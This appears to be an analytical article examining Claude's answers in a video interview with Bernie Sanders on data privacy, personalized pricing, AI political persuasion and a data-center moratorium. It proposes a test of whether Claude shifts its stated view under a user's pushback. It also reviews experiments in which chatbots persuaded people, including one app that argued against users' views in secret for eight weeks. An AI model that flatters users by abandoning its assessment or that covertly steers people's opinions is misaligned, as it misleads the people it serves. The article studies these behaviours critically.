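| After a bare objection | After the lobbying argument | After the opposing argument | What it would mean |
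|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | Claude goes wherever Sanders pushes, and his reasons add nothing |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | Claude responds to reasons on either side |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Claude accepts reasons only when they favor Sanders's known opinion |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | Disagreement alone accounts for half of the shift, and the reason for the rest |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Claude rarely moves, and the video caught an unusual reply |

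The opposing argument tests whether Claude is persuaded selectively. Without it, a Claude that accepts any argument a progressive senator likes would look the same as one that weighs arguments fairly. One of Schneier's readers tried something like this by pushing back on the interview while posing as the conservative writer William F. Buckley, but reported only that the results were "illuminating".

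A fifth message could give a true but irrelevant reason, such as the fact that data centers hold thousands of computers. If that changed Claude's answer as much as the lobbying argument did, Claude would be responding to the form of an argument rather than its content.

Each message needs many runs. With 100 runs per message, the difference between two messages in how often Claude ends up supporting a moratorium would have a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points. With six runs each, the margin could be nearly 57 points. The exact model is uncertain, so the best test would cover every Sonnet model available in March 2026, with and without the app's system prompt. Bailey and his assistant did all their work in about half an hour, so this larger test shouldn't take long.

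A mixed result seems most likely, with a bare objection moving Claude part of the way and the lobbying argument moving it further. Sonnet 5 usually adopted a user's unsupported answer, and it adopted a credible source's answer even more often. A bare objection might have less effect on a political question, since Claude rarely gave Timoneda's users an opinion on abortion. But those users were asking Claude to take a side, whereas Sanders was disagreeing with one it had already begun to take.

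## Was Claude right about data collection?

Claude was largely right about what companies collect and combine, and right that few people read the terms they accept. Its claims about prices went further than the public evidence supports. Its worst mistake was to tell Sanders that AI companies' "entire business model" depends on personal data, which is not true of its maker, Anthropic.

Claude mostly spoke of "companies", but its description covers at least four businesses.

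| Business | What it does with personal data | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | Gather it from apps, shops and public records, then sell lists and profiles | Advertisers, insurers, campaigns and other companies |
| Advertising platforms, such as Facebook and Google Search | Record what people do on their own services and on many other sites, then choose ads for them | Advertisers, for access to users |
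| Retailers that personalize prices | Use it to choose a price or discount for each shopper | Shoppers |
| Chatbot providers | Store conversations and often train models on them | Subscribers, software developers and sometimes advertisers |

### What companies collect and combine

Claude listed browsing history, location, purchases, searches and how long someone pauses on a web page. Much of the best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. In February 2024 it announced that the antivirus company Avast would pay $16.5 million for selling its users' browsing histories after promising to protect them from tracking. In December 2024 it accused the location data company Gravy Analytics of selling records of people's movements. Gravy had claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about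 a billion phones.

The detail about pausing on a page describes an ordinary practice, since common analytics software measures how long visitors stay on each page. The FTC reported in January 2025 that retailers can also track mouse movements and the products people leave unbought in an online cart, and can use both to tailor prices.

Claude was also right that companies combine such data into profiles. When the FTC studied nine data brokers in 2014, it found that one had 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer. Brokers sorted people into groups such as "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest". Most of those people had never dealt with the brokers, which supports Claude's statement that brokers trade people's data without their knowledge.

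A detailed profile can still be wrong. In a 2019 study, Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested audience lists from data brokers and found that only about 42% of the people listed as men were men. Claude called the profiles "incredibly detailed" but didn't mention such errors. They can also do harm, for instance when a company turns someone down because of a false record.

The "AI systems" that Claude said analyze the data are mostly programs that predict which ad a person will click or which post will keep them scrolling, not chatbots. Advertising platforms were using these programs long before ChatGPT. Claude told Sanders that profiles affect ads and social media feeds, and the platforms tell advertisers and users the same thing. But Sanders had asked what "AI collects", so a viewer could easily have thought that chatbots gather everything on Claude's list.

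### Surveillance pricing

The Mary Sue quotes Claude as saying that AI uses the profiles to decide "what prices you're shown". The FTC began studying this in 2024, when it ordered documents from eight consultants, financial firms and analytics companies that help other businesses set prices. According to *Will this be on the exam*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025, days before the change of administration, and relied on documents from six of the eight companies.

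The staff found that these companies hold data that shoppers provide directly, data from other sources, and guesses drawn from both. The companies' tools can influence the price a shopper sees. In a post about the findings, the FTC said that techniques for targeting ads can "potentially" target prices too. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further and said that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices.

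Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented from the release. He accused the agency of rushing to meet "a nakedly political deadline" and pointed out that it had said in its own summaries that more work was needed to identify definite effects on prices. He had a point, because the documents came from companies that sell pricing tools. They are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they can't show how often two shoppers pay different amounts because of their profiles.

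In a test published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check prices on Instacart, the grocery delivery service, for the same products in the same shop at the same moment. Nearly three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended its price tests soon afterward. People can therefore see different prices even if no one has looked at their profiles.

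Personal prices can help some shoppers and hurt others. Suppose one shopper would pay up to $12 for an item and another would pay up to $8. If the item costs the shop $2, its most profitable single price is $8, which brings in $12 of profit from two sales. Personal prices raise that profit to $16, and the first shopper pays $4 more. If the item costs the shop $6, the most profitable single price is $12, and the second shopper doesn't buy it. With personal prices, that shopper can buy it for $8. But a shop that knew exactly what everyone would pay could charge each of them that amount, so no one would get a bargain. The FTC made a similar point in a policy statement it proposed in August 2026, saying that consumers become less likely to benefit as the practice becomes "more sophisticated" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026).

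In PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, a retail trade association says its members don't use personal data to raise prices, because they would lose their customers' loyalty. That doesn't rule out personal discounts, which can have the same effect. A shop can raise the price for everyone and send coupons only to the customers it would otherwise expect to lose.

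Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which on 28 October 2026 announced orders requiring nine companies to explain what data and tools they use to set prices (FTC, 2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The delivery and ride companies must do the same for drivers' pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports Ferguson saying that consumers deserve to know whether companies use their browsing to work out the most they would pay.

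The new orders go to companies that sell to the public, so their responses could supply the evidence that was missing in 2025. The companies have 45 days to respond, until around mid-December. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. But Ferguson indicated in an interview, cited in the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*, that the agency also has enforcement investigations under way.

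The evidence so far supports a weaker version of Claude's claim, that companies have the data and tools to set personal prices and that some probably do. Nobody has shown publicly that companies use profiles to set most of the prices people see.

Lawmakers have begun to regulate personalized pricing without waiting for proof. Since 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers when they use personal data to set a price. Maryland was the first state to restrict the practice in grocery stores, and Connecticut and New Jersey followed. New Jersey also has a law on data-driven pricing in housing. Seattle's city council voted to ban personalized prices at grocery chains with at least 20 stores, starting in September 2027, but the ban allows ordinary loyalty programs. New York City is considering a ban that would cover most industries.

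InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes the FTC's admission that Congress hasn't given it the power to prohibit personalized pricing "in all circumstances". Holland & Knight (2026) explain that under the proposed policy, the agency could instead treat a failure to disclose the practice as unfair or deceptive.

### Terms that few people read

There is good evidence for Claude's claim that people click "agree" without reading the terms. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. People probably read even less than they admit. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause.

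Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Cliff Bentz, a Republican congressman from Oregon, told a House subcommittee that he, too, often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes". At the same hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said that few consumers read these policies and none has the power to change them.

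Her second point matters more than Claude's. Someone who read every word of the terms would usually still have to accept them or go without the service. People often don't have even that choice with a data broker, because they accepted the terms of some app that later passed their data on.

### What chatbot providers do with conversations

Claude accepted Sanders's premise that AI companies "use people's personal information to make money", although the premise fits some companies much better than others. The table shows how the main consumer chatbots handled conversations in the United States when the video came out in March 2026.

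| Provider | Training on conversations | How long it keeps them | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to five years if it may train on them, otherwise up to 30 days after the user deletes them | None |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 more days | Testing ads on its free and cheapest plans |
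| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default, but up to three years for those that human reviewers have seen | None in the Gemini app |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes, with no general way to opt out | No fixed period | Uses conversations to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram |

These are the rules for consumers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't train on the data of their business customers by default.

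Meta fits Claude's description best. It makes almost all its money from advertising, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its chatbot to decide which ads and posts to show them. It said it would leave out conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics. Google also makes most of its money from advertising, but in January 2026 it said it had no plans to put ads in Gemini. OpenAI makes most of its money from subscriptions and developers. When it started testing ads in February, it promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or share users' conversations with them.

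The description fits Anthropic least well, because the company sells access to Claude and gets most of its revenue from businesses. Masnick correctly says in Techdirt that Anthropic doesn't sell data to advertisers or build advertising profiles, but he leaves out a change the company made seven months before the video.

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' conversations unless they gave permission, for instance by sending feedback. It then announced that it would train on new and resumed conversations unless users opted out. Existing users had to choose by early October. They saw a window with a large button marked "Accept" and, beneath it, a smaller switch for training that was already on. For anyone who left it on, Anthropic extended the time it could keep the data to five years. The company said the change would help it build better and safer models.

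This brought Anthropic into line with its competitors. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six large American developers, including the four in the table, and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default.

Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials did not mention any of this. The company kept its promise of no ads in Claude while it trained on conversations, but a viewer who saw the word "Betrayal" on screen might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic did not use conversations. The promise is also not permanent. In a blog post published with the commercials, Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

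Claude was wrong that Anthropic's whole business depends on personal data, but the company does get some value from its customers' conversations. Claude also told Sanders that companies should need "explicit consent" to use people's data. A setting that is on by default is a weak form of consent, so Anthropic's practice fell short of the rule Claude recommended.

"You really can't" is partly a judgment, and a company without ads can still give people reasons to be careful. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order stood for several months. A provider may therefore be unable to keep a promise to delete data. The settings do make a difference, however, and a viewer told only that nobody can trust AI companies wouldn't have learned that Claude has a setting that controls whether conversations are used for training.

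### Does it matter that Claude mixed them up?

Masnick argues that lumping these businesses together leads to rules that suit none of them. Data brokers mostly don't deal with the public, so the law has to control how they collect and sell data. He says social media companies keep their data and sell advertisers access to users, rather than selling the data as brokers do, so a ban on selling data would barely affect them. Training AI models is a third problem.

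One of his readers replied that a comprehensive privacy law could ban a practice for everyone. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, similarly calls basic federal protections for personal information an "essential foundation" for governing AI.

The way data moves between companies also favors the reader. Brokers supply data to advertisers, and the companies in the FTC's pricing study combined retailers' data with data from other sources. Some companies belong in more than one row of the table. Meta has both an advertising platform and a chatbot, and Walmart sells ads as well as groceries. A law that covered only one kind of business would leave gaps that other kinds could use.

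Masnick's argument is stronger on how to write the rules. Claude proposed a right to have one's data deleted, which can apply to both data brokers and chatbot providers but needs different rules for each. With data brokers, the main difficulty is that people don't know which ones to ask. California solved this with a website where residents can send one request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. A chatbot provider can easily find a conversation, but deleting it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

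The main privacy bill in Congress shows what a general law can miss. According to Roll Call's summary, House Republicans' SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of targeted ads, the sale of their data, and profiling used for decisions "with a legal effect". A higher price for cereal probably has no legal effect, so people might not be able to opt out of profiling used to set it. The bill would also limit companies to the data they need for the purposes they disclose, but a chatbot provider could probably keep using data for training if it disclosed that purpose.

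Claude's vagueness would therefore do little harm in an argument for a general privacy law, as long as someone distinguishes between the kinds of business before writing the details. It does more harm to viewers who want to protect themselves, because opting out of chatbot training and asking data brokers to delete a file each affect only one kind of business.

### US privacy law at the end of 2026

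The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. It relies on state laws and laws for particular sectors, as ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) explains. By June 2026, 22 states had passed general privacy laws, though some were not yet in effect. The laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama start in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont starts in 2028, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026). New Jersey is extending its rules for data brokers, and Delaware will require businesses to check on the outside companies that receive their customers' data.

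Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 never got a vote in the full House, and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 also failed. John Joyce, a Republican from Pennsylvania, introduced the third, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*.

All three ran into a dispute over preemption, or whether a federal law should replace state laws on the same subject. Republicans argue that businesses need one national standard. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the June hearing that the SECURE Data Act would stop Maryland from protecting residents' sensitive information from sale and would end California's system for deleting data from every broker at once. Democrats also object that individuals could not sue under the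 bill, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

Narrower bills have done slightly better. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* reports that the IAPP, a professional association of privacy experts, was tracking 49 federal proposals in September. Two had become law, both in 2025. The Take It Down Act deals with intimate images published without consent, and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act restricts credit bureaus' sale of information about mortgage applicants. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that a children's online safety bill with provisions on data brokers also advanced in June, when House members reached a bipartisan deal.

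In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". Democrats then won both chambers in November. Pallone is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee and has been expanding his inquiries into personalized pricing, as Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. He is unlikely to advance the SECURE Data Act as written. Any bill he prefers would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

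Sanders predicted that strict data rules were not going to happen soon, and at the federal level he has been right so far. He blamed the AI companies' political spending, but the experts Quinlan interviewed pointed to the fight over preemption, the midterm elections and Congress's other priorities.

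## Does AI profiling threaten democracy?

Claude's argument that microtargeting threatens democracy has four steps:

1. Campaigns can find a voter's particular weaknesses, such as money worries or loneliness, in that voter's data.
2. AI lets them write a message to fit each weakness and send such messages to millions of people.
3. Other people can't see the messages.
4. Voters therefore lose a shared picture of events, and democratic choice suffers.

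Claude also implicitly assumed that a message works better when it is tailored to the voter. Otherwise, a campaign would gain little from detailed profiles and could just as well send everyone its best advertisement. Researchers have tested this assumption more than any other part of the argument, and most have found that tailoring adds little.

### Finding voters' weaknesses

Campaigns can learn a lot about voters. In the United States they start with public voter files, which list who is registered and who voted in past elections, and add data from brokers. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation that combined polls with municipal data to work out where parties' supporters lived. More than 70 political parties hired the foundation.

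Online behavior gives clues to more private traits. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook pages that 58,000 volunteers had "liked" to tell Democrats from Republicans, and were right about 85% of the time. Their predictions of personality, which is closer to what Claude meant by weaknesses, were much less accurate.

The Mary Sue called the Cambridge Analytica scandal "a prelude" to the targeting Claude described. Cambridge Analytica was a British consulting firm that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential campaign. In 2014, it paid Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his personality quiz app. It collected their public profiles, birthdays, home cities and page likes, and took the same data from their Facebook friends, who had never agreed to it. Facebook later estimated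 that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan used the likes to predict personality scores, which he matched to American voter records.

Nobody has shown that this changed the result of an election. Cruz's aides told The New York Times that in an early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the firm identified as his supporters preferred other candidates. Kogan told the British Parliament that the scores were of little use for targeting individuals. Britain's data protection regulator, which had seized the firm's servers, concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common methods and that some of its staff had worried about its exaggerated claims. The scandal is good evidence that a company can take data from millions of people without their consent, but not that using the data wins elections.

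### Persuasive, or persuasive because it is targeted?

A message is persuasive if it changes people's minds, but targeting works only if it changes more minds than sending everyone the campaign's best single message would.

Suppose a campaign has two ads and two equally large groups of voters. The ad about jobs raises support by 6 points among voters who worry about money and by 2 points among the others. The ad about schools does the reverse. Showing either ad to everyone would raise support by 4 points on average. Showing each group the ad that works better on it would raise support by 6 points, so targeting adds 2 points.

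Now suppose the jobs ad raises support by 6 points in the first group and 5 in the second, while the schools ad raises it by 3 and 4. The jobs ad is very persuasive, with an average effect of 5.5 points, but targeting adds nothing because the jobs ad is the better choice for both groups.

Targeting helps only when different people respond best to different messages. To measure its effect, an experiment has to compare a tailored message with a good untailored one. Comparing the tailored message with no message shows only whether the tailored message was persuasive.

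### What tailoring adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that seems to support Claude most strongly. In it, 900 people debated online for about ten minutes with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, on topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

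When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, the odds that they would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such details. That figure reflects both the switch to a machine opponent and the addition of personal data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher than in the same human debates, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

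To measure the effect of the personal details, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without them. The researchers originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the result to P = 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The best estimate is still that the details raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The study is too small to tell whether tailoring helped a great deal or not at all.

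A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small but clear benefit from personalizing what models said. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three methods of personalization: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labeled with personal data, and using such data to pick the most promising of several replies.

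Personalization added an average of 0.43 points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. By comparison, a model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence added another 2.3 points, about five times the average effect of personalization, but also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

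Even the "untargeted" models in this study could respond to what participants told them. A chatbot can learn about someone's worries by asking, so some of the benefit of tailoring may not require a profile. A campaign that wants to exploit those worries could get people to reveal them in conversation instead of buying their data.

The same distinction matters for the experiments on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), this is about four times the average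 effect of political ads tested in earlier elections. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after they talked to a chatbot that favored him, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot avoided facts and evidence.

In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that did not personalize its arguments. Leaving out the personalization made no significant difference to how people said they would vote, so it was apparently not what made the chatbots persuasive.

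Two smaller projects tested tailored messages with similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages to fit each participant's demographic details, and these were no more persuasive than its general ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found customized messages "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message".

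Some research supports Claude's argument. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky matched political ads to people's personalities, and people rated the matched ads as more persuasive. The effects were small, though the researchers argue that they matter when a campaign reaches millions. Ratings of ads are also weaker evidence of persuasion than changes in opinion. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested ads in advance and used the results to choose which ad to show to whom. When all the ads concerned the same policy, this was at least 70% more effective than other strategies, though mainly on one of the two issues tested. Using more than one fact about a person to choose ads brought no further benefit, so a campaign may need to know a voter's party but not details such as how long the voter pauses on a web page.

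None of these experiments tested exactly what Claude described. They used demographic details, opinions and personality, not debt or loneliness, and few ethics boards would let researchers exploit someone's loneliness. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, said that their result might be a "lower bound" for what AI can do with personal data. Newer models may be better at using it. But the evidence so far suggests that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly, which doesn't require knowing anything about the listener.

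*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how well chatbots and a campaign-style video persuaded people that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition at state colleges. The video raised support by about 14 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20. Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested. An AI that argues well with everyone may be a bigger danger than the use of profiles by campaigns that Claude warned Sanders about, and privacy laws would do little to prevent it.

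### Reaching voters at scale

AI makes it easy to write a different message for every voter. Getting voters to read or discuss those messages is harder. Most participants in the experiments knew they were taking part in a study, and the researchers paid them to have the conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the people in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the AI would be as persuasive in a real campaign.

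In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting to know it. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, until late September 2026, the app secretly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. At the end, the chatbot openly argued against the views of some of the other users in a single conversation with each.

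| | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The secret campaign failed partly because the app mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see one changed their views only slightly. Users also rated the app as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

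This experiment shows how hard it would be for an AI company to steer its users, which is not quite Claude's scenario. A campaign can text voters instead of waiting for them to bring up politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But voters can ignore a text, while the participants in most of these experiments were paid to answer.

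The midterm elections of November 2026 are the obvious place to look for the campaigns Claude described, but the figures available so far are mostly about voters who consult chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. Only about 0.51% were about elections or voting, though at Claude's scale that may still be a lot of conversations, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own app, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. These figures don't cover the targeted ads and texts that campaigns sent. A month after the election, there is no good public evidence that AI targeting changed the result of any race, but it is too early for careful studies.

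### Messages that others cannot see

Claude overstated how secret political messages are. Facebook and Google have kept public archives of political ads since 2018, so a reporter or a rival campaign can look up many of the ads a candidate is running. The archives don't show exactly who received each ad or why, and they don't include texts, emails or conversations with a campaign's chatbot. Sponsors can also avoid the disclosure rules. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) could examine undisclosed Facebook ads from 2016 only because about 13,500 people had agreed to use software that recorded every ad they saw.

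Campaigns sent different messages to different people long before AI. A candidate who talks about jobs in one letter and immigration in another isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. The harm is clearer when the messages contradict each other. If a candidate privately promises farmers more water and environmentalists less irrigation, neither group knows to object to what the other was promised. Opponents and journalists also can't correct a false claim they don't know about.

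Telling people that an ad is targeted may not be enough to protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a pop-up warning with ads tailored to their personality, but the tailored ads kept their persuasive advantage. A public archive would help by letting other people answer the ad.

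Claude's claim that targeting destroys a shared picture of events is the least tested part of its argument. The nearest evidence is about social media feeds. For three months during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. The users' political opinions and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and the study was about posts rather than ads. But it gives little support to the idea that a few targeted messages put voters in "different information worlds", especially since those voters also watch television and talk to their neighbors.

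### Harm without much persuasion

Claude's argument could hold even if profiling doesn't change people's minds, because a campaign can also win by keeping its opponent's supporters at home. It may be easier to discourage someone from voting than to convert them, and false information can keep people from voting without any persuasion. In 2016, someone posing as Hillary Clinton's campaign ran ads telling people to "Avoid the line. Vote from home." A Russian group pretending to be African American bought a Facebook ad telling people, "Don't go to vote". The group chose its audience by interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X", so it didn't need elaborate psychological profiles.

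Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign, which Cambridge Analytica had helped with, put about 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The Trump campaign denied trying to stop them from voting.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such ads work. They identified 59,771 ads shown in the six weeks before the 2016 election that called for a boycott, misled people about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate the target probably supported. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties in closely contested states saw the most. According to public records, 65.9% of people who had seen at least one of the ads voted, compared with 67.8% of similar people who hadn't. The difference was much larger among the non-white voters whom the ads targeted most.

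But this was not an experiment, so the people who saw the ads may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Their turnout was not significantly lower than that of people who had seen no political ads. Ordinary political ads were associated with higher turnout, so they may have contributed to the gap by encouraging people in the comparison group to vote. The researchers also say the difference amounts to about 4.7 million votes nationally, which is roughly the result of applying it to all 250 million adults in the country, as if everyone had seen the ads.

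Chatbot experiments give mixed evidence on turnout. In the American study by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that favored Trump made his supporters say they were more likely to vote but didn't significantly discourage Harris's supporters. In Poland, chatbots increased the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, but the effect largely disappeared without personalization. Supporters of his opponent showed no such pattern. Personalization may therefore matter more for turnout than for opinions, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one candidate's supporters in one country.

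Small effects can also decide close elections. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 10,700 votes out of 4.8 million, so Clinton would have won the state if about 5,400 of his voters, or 0.11% of the total, had switched to her. None of these experiments could reliably detect an effect that small. Even Velez and colleagues' estimate of a 1-point shift has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, which would cancel some of the effect unless one side has much better AI or far more money.

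That inequality may be the best reason to worry. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Even without personal data, a campaign that can afford millions of such conversations would have an advantage that volunteers couldn't match.

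Profiles also give governments power, as Claude said in its closing remarks. An official who knows which people attended a protest or donated to an opponent can threaten them without having to persuade them of anything. Experiments on persuasion can't measure that danger, which depends on personal data much more directly than Claude's example of campaign messages does.

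## Would a data center moratorium protect privacy?

Sanders's remedy in the video was a pause on building data centers, and Claude came round to it after he brought up the industry's political spending. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to stop rules like the ones Claude had suggested.
2. Those rules therefore won't pass any time soon.
3. Lawmakers should therefore pause new data centers, which would give them time and leverage to pass the rules.

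The companies did set aside that kind of money, though they spent much less on races for Congress. The third step of the argument is weaker, because money that can stop a privacy law can probably stop a national moratorium too, and a pause on new data centers wouldn't interrupt the data collection that Claude described.

### What the industry spent

Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started with around $100 million and wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Meta's super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, backs candidates for state office. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65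 million on state races through this committee and three others.

That makes about $165 million before the video came out, not counting ordinary lobbying, so "hundreds of millions" was a little high for the election funds alone.

Not all AI companies were on the same side, however. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. The first $20 million came a month before the video. So when Claude agreed with Sanders that AI companies were paying to block regulation, Anthropic was funding a group that campaigns for more regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be used on elections, but that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

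The table shows Gage's count of what AI-focused super PACs had spent for or against candidates for Congress by 6 November, three days after the midterms.

| Side | Spending |
|---|---|
| For light regulation, mainly Leading the Future | $27.9 million |
| For stronger rules, including Public First and groups opposed to the industry's power | $44.4 million |
| Total | $72.3 million |

Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total at $79 million. Neither total includes Meta's spending on state races, and both may also omit ads that don't name a candidate. Even so, supporters of regulation outspent opponents by about 1.6 to 1 in congressional races, which viewers wouldn't guess from the video.

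### Did the money work?

Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

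After that, the network mostly avoided close races. It entered three in the general election and lost all of them, including a Senate race in South Carolina where the Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the network's main donors, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Democrats won so many seats that it is hard to say how much AI contributed to these defeats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters said the same about other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

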